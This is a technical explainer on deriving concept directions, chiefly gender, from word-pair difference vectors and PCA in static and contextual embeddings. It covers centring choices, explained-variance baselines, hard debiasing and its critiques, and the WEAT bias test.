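# Finding concept directions in contextual embeddings from word pairs and principal components

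## Word vectors, difference vectors and principal components

Language models, and the simpler systems that came before them, represent words as vectors, which are lists of usually several hundred or several thousand numbers. A concept direction is a line through the space of these vectors along which one property varies. For example, words for women might lie towards one end and words for men towards the other. A researcher can use this direction to measure how strongly a model associates *nurse* with women, or try to change the association by altering the vectors along the line.

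To find a direction, researchers usually start with pairs of words that differ mainly in the property, such as *she* and *he*. They subtract one vector from the other in each of these defining pairs, then run principal component analysis (PCA) on the differences. PCA is a standard statistical method for finding the direction along which a set of points varies most. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, applied this method to gender in word vectors from news articles, and other researchers have since applied it to much larger models and to other properties. The method leaves open what to subtract before running PCA, and that choice can turn the resulting direction by ninety degrees.

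### Vectors for words, in and out of context

An embedding is a vector that a program learns for a word from the words that tend to occur near it. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), describes word2vec, one of the best-known programs for learning embeddings. Word2vec trains a small classifier on running text to predict whether one word is likely to occur near another. It then uses the classifier's learned weights, not its predictions, as the embeddings. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings.

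The widely used methods word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector. *Mouse* therefore has the same vector whether it means the rodent or the computer accessory. Language models such as BERT and GPT-2 produce contextual embeddings, computing a separate vector for each occurrence of a word, so *she* has different vectors in a sentence about a surgeon and in one about a ship.

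Even a single occurrence of a word has more than one contextual vector. These models pass each word (strictly, each token, which may be only part of a word) through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* describes each layer as adding to one running vector, the residual stream, without replacing it. The vector therefore has the same number of entries at every depth, and a researcher can read it after any layer.

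A concept direction found at one layer of a language model may be close to useless at another. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) followed 17 concepts through 29 language models and compared each concept's direction at the start and end of the range of layers where it takes shape. The cosine between the two directions (1 if identical, 0 if perpendicular) averaged 0.285 over the 493 combinations of concept and model. Estimation noise alone would have lowered it only to about 0.970.

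### Dot product, cosine and projection

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results: $u \cdot v = \sum_k u_k v_k$. It is large when both vectors have large values in the same places. It is also large when the vectors are simply long, and length is often a nuisance. In the most basic embeddings, which just count neighbouring words, frequent words have longer vectors because they occur alongside more of everything, as Jurafsky and Martin point out. Dividing by the two lengths removes the effect and leaves the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

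$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for perpendicular vectors, to −1 for opposite ones. The textbook's example represents words by how often *pie*, *data* and *computer* occur near them. With these counts, the cosine between *digital* and *information* is 0.996, while the cosine between *cherry* and *information* is 0.018. Many researchers, including Bolukbasi and colleagues, first rescale every word vector to length 1, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine.

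If $v$ is a unit vector (a vector of length 1), then $w \cdot v$ is the projection of $w$ on $v$, which measures how far $w$ extends in the direction of $v$. This projection is the word's score on the property.

In an invented example with two entries per vector, *she* is (0.28, 0.96) and *he* is (−0.28, 0.96). Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine is 0.84, about what one would expect of two words used in nearly the same way. Subtracting *he* from *she* cancels the large second entry, which they share, and leaves the difference vector (0.56, 0). Rescaling this to length 1 gives the direction (1, 0). A third word with the vector (0.6, 0.8) has a projection of 0.6 on this direction, which suggests that it is more closely associated with *she* than with *he*.

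### Why one pair is not enough

The difference between the vectors for *she* and *he* is a concept direction, and sometimes a usable one, but two words never differ in exactly one respect. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of *man*, which people also use as an exclamation (*oh man!*), as a word for humans in general, and as a verb (*man the station*). *Woman* doesn't share these uses, so subtracting one vector from the other leaves traces of them in the result. Similarly, *grandfather* has a verb sense, as in *grandfather a regulation*, that *grandmother* lacks. Different pairs also carry different stereotypes, and chance variation in word counts adds noise to every vector because any collection of text is finite.

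Word frequency is another possible confound. One word in a pair is often much more common than the other, and rescaling the vectors to length 1 removes the effect of frequency on length but not any effect on direction.

If none of this happened, gender would be a fixed offset, and *grandmother* minus *grandfather* would equal *gal* minus *guy*. Real difference vectors are not parallel. A more realistic picture writes the difference for pair $i$ as

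$$d_i = c + e_i$$

where $c$ is the shift that all the pairs share and $e_i$ is whatever is peculiar to pair $i$: the nautical and exclamatory uses of *man*, the legal use of *grandfather*, plain noise. Pooling several pairs helps because the $e_i$ point in different directions and partly cancel. If they are independent of one another, averaging $n$ differences shrinks the typical leftover by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so ten pairs reduce it to about a third.

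Pooling does not remove an unwanted difference that all the pairs share. If the female word were the rarer one in every pair, $c$ would include rarity as well as gender, even after adding a hundred more such pairs.

The obvious way to pool the difference vectors is to average them. Their average, the mean difference $m$, is a reasonable concept direction when rescaled to length 1. Unlike averaging, PCA provides further components, in case a property needs a concept subspace of several dimensions rather than a line, and a measure of how far the pairs agree. It also extends to sets of three or more words, which Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted so that their method would cover race and religion as well as gender.

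### Principal components

As *PCA-Plus*, a paper on biological data, describes it, PCA moves the centre of a cloud of points to the origin and then rotates the axes until one of them accounts for as much of the variation as possible. If the cloud is shaped like a cigar, that axis runs along the cigar's length. The next axis must be perpendicular to the first and accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on until the dimensions run out.

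In symbols, take points $x_1,\dots,x_N$ whose mean is zero. Their variance along a unit vector $v$ is $v^\top C v$, where

$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i x_i^\top$$

is the covariance matrix. The unit vector that makes this variance largest is the top eigenvector of $C$. (An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix stretches without turning, its eigenvalue is the factor of the stretch, and the top one has the largest eigenvalue.) This is the first principal component. Its eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ equals the variance along it, so dividing $\lambda_1$ by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the component's explained variance, its share of the total spread.

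Running PCA on the word vectors themselves, without subtracting within pairs, might not give gender as the first component, because the largest variation among *she*, *he*, *mother*, *father* and the rest may well be between pronouns and family words. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, illustrate a case where the first component of the raw vectors is nearly perpendicular to the shift that separates the two classes.

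### The procedure

The whole method, then, runs as follows.

1. Choose $n$ defining pairs $(a_i, b_i)$ and keep them in a consistent order, with the female word first, for example.
2. Obtain a vector for every word. With static embeddings this means looking it up and, usually, rescaling it to length 1. With a language model it also means choosing the sentences, the layer and the position in the sentence at which to read the vector. Using the same sentence twice with a single word swapped keeps most other things equal.
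3. Subtract, to get $d_i = a_i - b_i$. Some researchers rescale each difference to length 1 as well. PCA works with squared lengths, so without rescaling a difference twice as long as the others counts four times as much.
4. Centre the data.
5. Run PCA and keep the first component $v$, or the first few for a concept subspace.
6. Fix the sign of $v$.
7. Score any new word $w$ by its projection $w \cdot v$.

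The sign has to be chosen separately because if $v$ is a first principal component, so is $-v$, and which one a program returns has nothing to do with gender. Responsibly, an open-source toolkit for measuring bias in embeddings, chooses the sign with a reference pair. It takes the cosine between $v$ and the difference between the two reference words' vectors, and reverses $v$ if the cosine is negative.

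Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) instead use all the pairs in EasySteer, their software package for steering, which means adding a direction to a language model's internal vectors to change its output. They average the projections of the positive examples, do the same for the negative ones, and reverse $v$ if the positive average is lower. For paired data, the difference between the averages is $m \cdot v$, so their rule checks whether $v$ points the same way as the mean difference. If $m \cdot v$ is close to zero, most likely because of the centring in step 4, the choice of sign is little better than random.

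A score of zero is not necessarily neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed that *male* and *female* both had positive projections on their gender direction, where positive was the female side, although *female* had the larger projection. They speculated that phrases such as *male nurse* might be the reason. Comparing the scores of two words is therefore safer than interpreting the sign of one.

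### What centring does

Within-pair centring subtracts each pair's midpoint, $(a_i+b_i)/2$, from both of its word vectors. This turns $a_i$ into $+d_i/2$ and $b_i$ into $-d_i/2$. The $2n$ points from $n$ pairs have a mean of zero because the two points from each pair cancel. If a PCA routine then subtracts the overall mean, the points don't change.

The covariance matrix of these points follows directly. Each pair contributes $\tfrac14 d_i d_i^\top$ twice, so

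$$C_{\text{pair}}=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} 2\cdot\frac{d_i d_i^\top}{4}=\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i d_i^\top$$

Now let $S$ be the covariance matrix of the differences around their mean $m$:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-m)(d_i-m)^\top=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i d_i^\top - m m^\top$$

Putting the two together gives

$$C_{\text{pair}}=\tfrac14\left(S+mm^\top\right)$$

The factor of a quarter changes neither the eigenvectors nor the shares of variance, so the first principal component after within-pair centring is the top eigenvector of $S+mm^\top$. For a unit vector $v$, $v^\top(S+mm^\top)v = v^\top S v + (m\cdot v)^2$, which is the variance of the pair differences along $v$ plus the square of their mean along $v$.

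In the formal statement of their algorithm, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtract each pair's mean from both of its word vectors. Vargas and Cotterell later proved, in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (2020), that for sets of two words the algorithm is PCA on a centred matrix whose rows are half the differences between the paired vectors.

Mean subtraction treats the differences $d_i$ as the points and subtracts their average $m$ from each, so the covariance matrix is $S$ alone. Dropping the term $mm^\top$ removes the shift that all the pairs share, but the pairs were collected to find that shift. PCA on $S$ instead finds the direction in which the differences vary most from pair to pair.

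Four differences are enough to show the effect: (2, 0.5), (2, −0.5), (2, 1) and (2, −1). The horizontal entry represents gender, on which the pairs agree, and the vertical entry represents their individual peculiarities. The mean difference $m$ is (2, 0). Around that mean, the horizontal variance is zero and the vertical variance is (0.25 + 0.25 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.625. Within-pair centring adds $2^2 = 4$ to the horizontal variance, so the first component is the horizontal axis, with 4/4.625 or about 86% of the variance. Mean subtraction leaves only the vertical variance, so the first component is the vertical axis, which explains 100% of the variance but contains no gender information.

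This failure gets worse as the differences become more alike. Im and Li consider the ideal case in which every difference is the same vector. The mean difference recovers that vector exactly, but PCA with mean subtraction cannot identify a direction, because $S$ is zero and no direction has more variance than any other. Within-pair centring would return the right direction, which would account for 100% of the spread.

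Standard PCA software nevertheless subtracts the mean from a list of differences. A user of the Python library scikit-learn complained on its mailing list that the help file for PCA didn't mention this step. Roman, in *unclear help file for sklearn.decomposition.pca*, replied that the definition of PCA probably covered this, but agreed that the documentation could be clearer. The source code, reproduced in watex's *Source code for sklearn.decomposition._pca*, includes a note that the function centres its input but does not rescale it.

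Centring the data before PCA is good practice in most cases. *randPedPCA*, a paper on PCA for large pedigrees, gives the usual reason, which is that if the columns have non-zero means, the first component tends to represent how far those means are from zero. That distance would be uninformative in a table of heights and weights, but with difference vectors it is what we want to know.

### One phrase, several procedures

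"PCA on the difference vectors" is therefore ambiguous. Without centring, PCA on the $d_i$ works on $S+mm^\top$, the same matrix as within-pair centring; with scikit-learn's default settings, it works on $S$. Bolukbasi and colleagues write in one section that they computed the principal components of ten difference vectors, but in a later one they describe the version with within-pair centring. According to a comment in Responsibly's code, the earlier wording is a mistake, because the code released with the 2016 study differs from it. Responsibly subtracts each pair's midpoint, as does WEFE, another toolkit for bias in embeddings. The documentation of AllenNLP's *bias direction* module mentions only the first principal component of the differences.

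EasySteer offers both. Xu and colleagues define "Center PCA" as PCA on the vectors of both members of each pair after subtracting the pair's midpoint, which is within-pair centring. "Diff PCA" applies PCA directly to the differences between positive and negative examples. It keeps the common shift only if the PCA routine does not remove the mean, which the formula doesn't specify. If the routine does remove it, the rule for fixing the sign can also fail. In the example with four differences, $v$ is then the vertical axis and $m\cdot v$ is zero, so the average projections of positive and negative examples are equal.

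Methods with similar names can also compute different things. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how language models represent the language of a text, uses the name "DIFFPCA" for a method that starts from problems in several translations. The method subtracts each problem's mean over the translations, rescales each remainder to length 1, and then runs centred PCA. With two translations, this would amount to within-pair centring with rescaled differences, because the remainders would come in opposite pairs and the final centring would change nothing.

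In some settings, the common part is a nuisance. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) studies 136 mathematical concepts, each with its own vector. Measured against a single baseline, the vectors were nearly parallel, with average cosines between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model, because they all contained a large component for mathematics in general. Subtracting the mean over all the concepts brought the average cosine to 0.00 and gave the best separation of related from unrelated concepts in all four models. This subtraction suits a study of how concepts differ from each other, but it would remove what ten gender pairs have in common, which is what someone using those pairs wants to find.

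### Flipping signs

If a routine always subtracts the mean, a simple workaround is to reverse some of the differences first. Replacing *she* minus *he* with *he* minus *she* changes the sign of $d_i$ but not the line on which it lies.

Reversing the second and fourth of the same four differences gives (2, 0.5), (−2, 0.5), (2, 1) and (−2, 1), with mean (0, 0.75). Subtracting that mean leaves horizontal entries of ±2 and vertical entries of ±0.25, so the variances are 4 and 0.0625. The first component is again the horizontal axis, which now accounts for about 98% of the variance.

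| Treatment of the four differences | Matrix that PCA works on | First component | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-pair centring | $S+mm^\top$, up to scale | horizontal | 86% |
| No centring | $S+mm^\top$ | horizontal | 86% |
| Mean subtraction | $S$ | vertical | 100% |
| Reverse every other difference, then subtract the mean | $S+mm^\top-m'm'^\top$ | horizontal | 98% |

The last matrix in the table shows why this works. Reversing $d_i$ leaves $d_i d_i^\top$ unchanged, so mean subtraction now removes only $m'm'^\top$, where $m'$ is the mean of the differences after the reversals. If about half of the differences have changed sign, the common shift nearly cancels out of $m'$ and so survives the subtraction. The improvement from 86% to 98% is an accident of which differences were reversed. This choice put most of the vertical spread into $m'$, and the subtraction then removed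 it. Reversing the first and second differences instead gives 86%.

In practice, researchers may choose the signs at random. The PCA recipe in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The expected covariance matrix is $(1-\tfrac1n)(S+mm^\top)$, which has the same eigenvectors as within-pair centring. With few pairs, however, a single draw can give a different result. If only the first of the four differences changes sign, the first component tilts away from the horizontal by about 6 degrees. All four get the same sign one time in eight, which gives the same result as subtracting the mean from the original differences. With ten pairs, that happens once in 512 draws. Within-pair centring avoids this randomness and requires no extra computation, so it seems the better default.

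### When the first component equals the mean difference

Within-pair centring keeps the common shift in the data, but PCA may not recover it if the disagreement in $S$ is large relative to the shift.

Call the largest eigenvalue of $S$ $s_1$, and the angle between the first component $v$ and the mean difference $\theta$. Since $v$ has at least as much variance along it as the direction of $m$ does,

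$$v^\top S v+\|m\|^2\cos^2\theta \;\ge\; \|m\|^2$$

and therefore

$$\sin^2\theta \le \frac{s_1}{\|m\|^2}$$

If the largest eigenvalue of $S$ is one hundredth of $\|m\|^2$, the first principal component and $m$ are within 6 degrees of each other. At one tenth, the bound is about 18 degrees. PCA and the plain average therefore give nearly the same direction when $\|m\|^2$ is much larger than that eigenvalue. Even when it isn't, the two directions coincide exactly if $m$ is an eigenvector of $S$ and $\|m\|^2$ plus the variance along $m$ is larger than the variance along any perpendicular direction. This happens in the four-difference example, where $S$ has no horizontal part to tilt the component.

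When the variance along the concept direction isn't the largest, the first principal component switches to another direction. If we triple the vertical entries in the example, the differences become (2, 1.5), (2, −1.5), (2, 3) and (2, −3). Their mean is still (2, 0), but their mean square is now 5.625 vertically and 4 horizontally, so PCA returns the vertical axis even with within-pair centring. The mean difference doesn't switch direction in this way, and Im and Li prove that it is the constant shift that carries negative examples to positive ones with the smallest average squared error. However, computing it requires knowing which word of each pair is which. Within-pair centring uses both $+d_i/2$ and $-d_i/2$, so the order of the words doesn't affect the line that PCA finds, only the sign of the direction along it.

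### Explained variance needs a baseline

The wrong axis in that last example explains 58% of the variance, which might look good in a results table. How good a share is depends first on the number of pairs.

Ten difference vectors span at most ten dimensions, whether the space has 300 or 4,000. PCA can therefore find at most ten components with nonzero variance (nine after mean subtraction). Their shares add up to 100%, so the average share is 10% regardless of what the data show about gender. With random vectors, every component's share is close to that average. Two random directions in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.06, so ten of them are almost perpendicular, and no single line can represent several at once. Random-matrix theory puts the components' shares between roughly 7% and 14%. Bolukbasi and colleagues simulated this by drawing ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions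 1,000 times and averaging the results. The shares declined gently and fairly evenly from the first component to the last. That curve is the baseline for a real result, so a first component with 14% of the variance from ten pairs is no evidence of a common direction.

The baseline rises quickly with fewer pairs. With three random differences, each component explains around a third of the variance. With two differences, the first component always explains at least half. The Responsibly library stops with an error if the first component explains less than 50%. This is a demanding test for ten pairs, but two pairs always pass it.

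When all the differences have length 1, explained variance also has a simple connection to how parallel they are. Let $\bar c$ be the average cosine between two different difference vectors. With within-pair centring the share of the first component is then at least

$$\|m\|^2=\frac1n+\left(1-\frac1n\right)\bar c$$

For ten pairs with an average cosine of 0.5, the share is at least 55%. With an average cosine of zero, the formula gives the baseline of 10%.

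A share of explained variance far above the baseline shows that the difference vectors have a common direction, but not which concept that direction represents. In the list where the female word is always the rarer one, the differences would reflect rarity as well as gender, which would raise the explained variance.

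## The gender subspace in word2vec

Bolukbasi and colleagues worked mainly with a public word2vec embedding trained on Google News text. It contains 300-dimensional vectors for 3 million English words and phrases. They rescaled every vector to length 1 and ran most of their experiments on 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases.

They began with the pair *she* and *he*, and projected the names of occupations onto the difference between the two vectors. *Homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* were at the female end, and *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege* at the male end. Ten US crowd workers then judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The rank correlation between the projections and these judgements was 0.51. GloVe vectors from a web crawl gave a similar ordering, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the two embeddings.

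Counting phrases would not have produced this ordering. Writers tend to leave out what they expect readers to assume, so *male nurse* is several times more frequent than *female nurse*. But the vectors depend on all the contexts in which a word appears, and *nurse* is closer to *female* than to *male*.

### The ten pairs

To get a more robust direction, Bolukbasi and colleagues chose ten defining pairs and tested how well each matched people's idea of gender. Crowd workers listed words that are gendered by definition, such as *waitress*, and words with a stereotypical association, such as *sewing* or *football*. From each list the researchers kept the 50 most frequent female and 50 most frequent male suggestions. They then used each pair to classify these words, labeling a word female if its vector was closer to the female member of the pair. Guessing would be right half the time.

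| Defining pair | Accuracy on definitional words | Accuracy on stereotypical words |
|---|---|---|
| she, he | 92% | 89% |
| her, his | 84% | 87% |
| woman, man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary, John | 75% | 87% |
| herself, himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter, son | 93% | 91% |
| mother, father | 91% | 85% |
| gal, guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl, boy | 90% | 86% |
| female, male | 84% | 75% |

When all vectors have length 1, a word is closer to *she* than to *he* exactly when its projection on *she* minus *he* is positive. The table therefore shows how well each difference vector works as a classifier. All ten do much better than chance. They average 86% on stereotypes and 88% on definitions, so a direction of this kind puts *sewing* on the same side as *waitress* and can't by itself separate stereotyped words from words that are gendered by definition.

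Bolukbasi and colleagues stated the next step for defining sets $D_1,\dots,D_n$, which may contain more than two words each. With $\mu_i$ as the mean of the vectors in set $D_i$, they computed

$$C=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{w\in D_i}(w-\mu_i)(w-\mu_i)^\top$$

and took its top $k$ eigenvectors as the bias subspace. For pairs, this is within-pair centring up to a scale factor. For gender they used only the first component, $g$.

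They rescaled the ten differences to length 1 and plotted the variance explained by each component. The first component explained most of the variance, whereas the first component of ten random unit vectors would explain about 14%. When all the differences have length 1, the share of variance a component explains equals the average squared cosine between it and the differences. A share of 50% would therefore mean a typical angle of 45 degrees between a pair's difference vector and $g$. The difference vectors are much more closely aligned than random vectors would be, but they are far from parallel.

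### Is the dominant direction gender?

Bolukbasi and colleagues hypothesised from this plot that the first component captures the gender subspace. The plot alone supports only the weaker claim that the ten differences share a direction. Ten pairs is also a small sample, and the pairs are not independent. *She* and *he*, *her* and *his*, and *herself* and *himself* are forms of the same two pronouns, so features specific to pronouns, as well as gender, could raise the explained variance.

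The crowd experiments help because they connect the vectors to something outside the embedding. However, they test the individual pairs, and the occupation ratings test *she* minus *he*, so neither tests $g$. The study's best-known picture, a scatter plot with gendered words on one side of a line and neutral words on the other, also uses *she* minus *he* as its horizontal axis. The researchers plotted only some of the words to keep it legible, and they gave no rule for choosing them. The plot is a good illustration but weak evidence about the other 26,000 words.

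Word frequency may be an unwanted contributor to the first principal component. In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) trained GloVe vectors on a large corpus, then retrained them after doubling the number of sentences containing *boy*. The difference vector between *boy* and *girl* changed in length by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for *man* and *woman*, and its cosines with the other difference vectors also changed more than the remaining cosines did. This experiment shows that frequency alone can affect the difference vectors used in PCA, but not that it accounts for a large part of the first component.

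So $g$ probably represents gender to a large extent, but it also reflects stereotype and, to some extent, word frequency. The evidence for this comes more from the crowdsourced words than from the explained variance. Other researchers have changed and shuffled the word pairs to test how the result depends on them.

### Direct and indirect bias

With a gender direction in hand, Bolukbasi and colleagues defined the direct bias of an embedding over a set $N$ of words that ought to be neutral:

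$$\text{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}|\cos(w,g)|^c$$

The exponent $c$ determines how strict the direct bias measure is. With $c=1$, the measure is the average absolute cosine between each word and the gender direction, and with $c=0$, any word with a nonzero projection onto that direction counts in full. "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" reports a direct bias of 0.08 for 327 occupations with $c=1$, and takes this as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial gender component.

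It is hard to tell whether a direct bias of 0.08 is large. If the occupation vectors pointed in random directions in 300 dimensions, the average would be about 0.046, so 0.08 is less than twice that baseline. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, trained word2vec vectors of different sizes on the same 23,000 Wikipedia articles and found that direct bias shrank towards zero as the number of dimensions grew. Cosines between arbitrary words shrank too, so the decline probably has little to do with gender. The number of dimensions could even change which of two text collections, Twitter or Wikipedia, had the higher direct bias. The ranking of professions was much steadier, at least from 128 dimensions upwards. Comparing *nurse* with *commander* in one embedding is therefore safer than comparing the direct bias of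 two embeddings.

Any error in $g$ also affects the measure. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) constructs an example with two word pairs whose differences point the same way horizontally but have larger, opposite vertical parts, so the first component is vertical. Direct bias is then 1, its maximum, for a word on the vertical axis, even though that word is on average equally similar to both groups. It is 0 for a word on the horizontal axis, which is as biased as it can be. The example is artificial, but Schröder and colleagues also found a first component in BERT that mostly reflected two atypical pairs out of 25.

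Indirect bias concerns two words that are both supposed to be neutral. *Receptionist*, for instance, is closer to *softball* than to *football*, perhaps only because *receptionist* and *softball* both have female associations. To measure this, Bolukbasi and colleagues split each word vector into its part along $g$ and the remainder, $w_\perp = w-(w\cdot g)g$. The gender component of the similarity between $w$ and $v$ is then

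$$\beta(w,v)=\frac{1}{w\cdot v}\left(w\cdot v-\frac{w_\perp\cdot v_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|\,\|v_\perp\|}\right)$$

which is the fraction of the similarity that disappears when gender is taken out of both vectors. For *receptionist* and *softball* it was 67%. For *pitcher* and *softball*, which belong together for obvious reasons, it was −1%.

### Neutralise and equalise

Bolukbasi and colleagues called their main method for removing bias hard debiasing. It has two steps after finding $g$.

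Neutralising takes every word that should be neutral, subtracts its projection along $g$, and rescales the result to length 1. Each of these words then has a score of exactly zero.

Equalising applies to pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather*, which should differ only in gender. The method replaces the parts of the two vectors outside the gender direction with their average. It then places the two words at equal distances on either side of zero along $g$, choosing the distance so that both vectors have length 1.

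In an invented two-dimensional example, $g$ is the horizontal axis, *female* is (0.6, 0.8) and *male* is (0.28, 0.96). Both words have positive scores on $g$, as they did in the real embedding. Their vertical entries average 0.88, and a vector of length 1 with that vertical entry has a horizontal entry of ±0.475. Equalising therefore moves *female* to (0.475, 0.88) and *male* to (−0.475, 0.88). A neutralised word such as (0, 1) then has a dot product of 0.88 with each.

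Every neutralised word is equally close to both members of every equalised pair, because the two members differ only along $g$ and the neutralised word has no component in that direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues proved this, and it holds whether or not $g$ really is gender.

The method still requires someone to decide which words are neutral. The researchers collected 218 gender-specific words using dictionary definitions, then trained a linear classifier to extend the list to the whole embedding. The classifier labelled 6,449 of the 3 million entries as gender-specific, and the researchers treated the rest as neutral. They also proposed a soft version of the method, which removes less bias in order to better preserve the similarities between words.

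### Fewer stereotyped analogies

To test hard debiasing, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated analogies of the form "*she* is to $x$ as *he* is to $y$". They chose pairs of words that were fairly similar to each other and for which $x$ minus $y$ pointed in nearly the same direction as *she* minus *he*. Ten crowd workers judged each of the top 150 analogies, and an analogy counted as stereotyped if at least five of them said so.

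Before debiasing, 19% of the 150 analogies were stereotyped, including *nurse* and *surgeon*. Afterwards, the figure was 6%. The number of analogies that workers considered appropriate, such as *queen* and *king*, stayed about the same. Soft debiasing removed fewer stereotypes.

The vectors scored about the same as before on standard benchmarks. Scores on two word-similarity tests went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and the score on an analogy test stayed at 57.0.

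The fall from 19% to 6% is less informative than it looks. After the method equalises *she* and *he*, their difference lies along $g$, while the difference between two neutralised words has no component along $g$, so the cosine between the two differences is zero. Two neutralised words such as *nurse* and *surgeon* can no longer score as an analogy for *she* and *he*, even if their vectors contain many other traces of gender. The stereotyped analogies that remain must nearly all contain a word from the gender-specific list.

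Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, found that the 2016 list included *wolf cub* and *Au Lait* but not *godfather*. They applied hard debiasing to word2vec vectors from Wikipedia and measured how many strongly gendered analogies remained. Hard debiasing with the 2016 list kept only 16.5% of the appropriate analogies but 80.0% of the biased ones. When they chose the words by a different rule and used the same kind of projection, 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the biased ones remained. Hard debiasing can therefore work poorly because of the choice of words, even with a good gender direction.

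### Gender without the gender direction

A more serious objection is that other words in the embedding still reveal a word's gender associations after neutralising. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested this on the hard-debiased vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues released and on GN-GloVe, an embedding that Zhao and colleagues trained to concentrate gender in the last entry of each vector so that users could drop it. They left out words that are gendered by definition, such as *mother*, and measured each remaining word's bias by its projection on *he* minus *she* before debiasing.

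First they took the 500 most female-biased and 500 most male-biased words and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide them into two groups without gender labels. If debiasing had removed all gender information, the groups would have matched the original bias for about half the words. In the hard-debiased embedding, they matched it for 92.5% of the words.

After debiasing, *nurse* is no closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. Gonen and Goldberg then counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours were male-biased before debiasing, and correlated this count with the word's own original bias, both for the whole vocabulary and for professions alone.

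They also trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words, using a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries. They then tested whether it could predict the original gender bias of the other 4,000 words from their vectors.

| Test | Original word2vec | Hard-debiased | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
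| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy on unseen words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Every number fell, but none came close to the level expected if the information were gone. This is because removing $g$ changes the dot product of two words, before rescaling, only by the product of their projections onto $g$. The change is 0.0064 for two words with projections of 0.08, the average for occupations, and only 0.09 for two words with projections of 0.3. Most words therefore keep nearly the same neighbours, as Gonen and Goldberg pointed out, and the neighbours of a stereotyped word tend to share its stereotype.

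It is less clear how much of what remains should be called gender bias. The most female-biased words included *petite*, *bra* and *breastfeeding*, and the most male-biased included *rookie*, *training camp* and *journeyman*. Words about bodies and words about sport would form separate clusters in any good embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues explicitly wanted to preserve associations within groups such as fashion words or football words, and Gonen and Goldberg's experiments don't separate the effect of topic from that of stereotype.

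This distinction makes little difference for some uses. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a program that learns to screen job applications from past decisions that favoured men. It could discriminate without using any word for gender, by learning to mark down applications that contain stereotypically female words, which are still easy to recognise as a group in the debiased vectors.

Vargas and Cotterell tested whether a non-linear subspace would capture gender better than a linear one. They used kernel PCA, which applies a non-linear function to the vectors before looking for principal components. In their classifier test on word2vec, debiasing with ordinary PCA reduced accuracy from 97.4% to 70.2%, and three non-linear versions reduced it to between 71.5% and 72.0%. Their figure after debiasing is lower than Gonen and Goldberg's, perhaps because they neutralised every word, including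 the gendered ones. They concluded that a linear subspace captures gender bias well. Their results do suggest that these kinds of non-linearity don't explain the gender information left after debiasing. But the classifier is still right 70% of the time, so one linear direction does not capture all of that information.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Direct bias depends on $g$, so it cannot detect associations in other directions. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) avoids this by comparing sets of words directly. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) modelled WEAT on a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair concepts.

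WEAT uses two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$, such as career and family words. The association of a single word $w$ is its average cosine with one attribute set minus its average cosine with the other:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size is the difference between the two target sets, in standard deviations:

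$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}$$

The effect size can range from −2 to 2. The p-value is the share of other equal splits of the target words that give a larger difference than the one observed. In GloVe vectors trained on web text, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found an effect size of 1.81 for male and female names with career and family words. The effect size was 1.06 for mathematics and arts words with male and female terms, and 1.24 for science and arts words.

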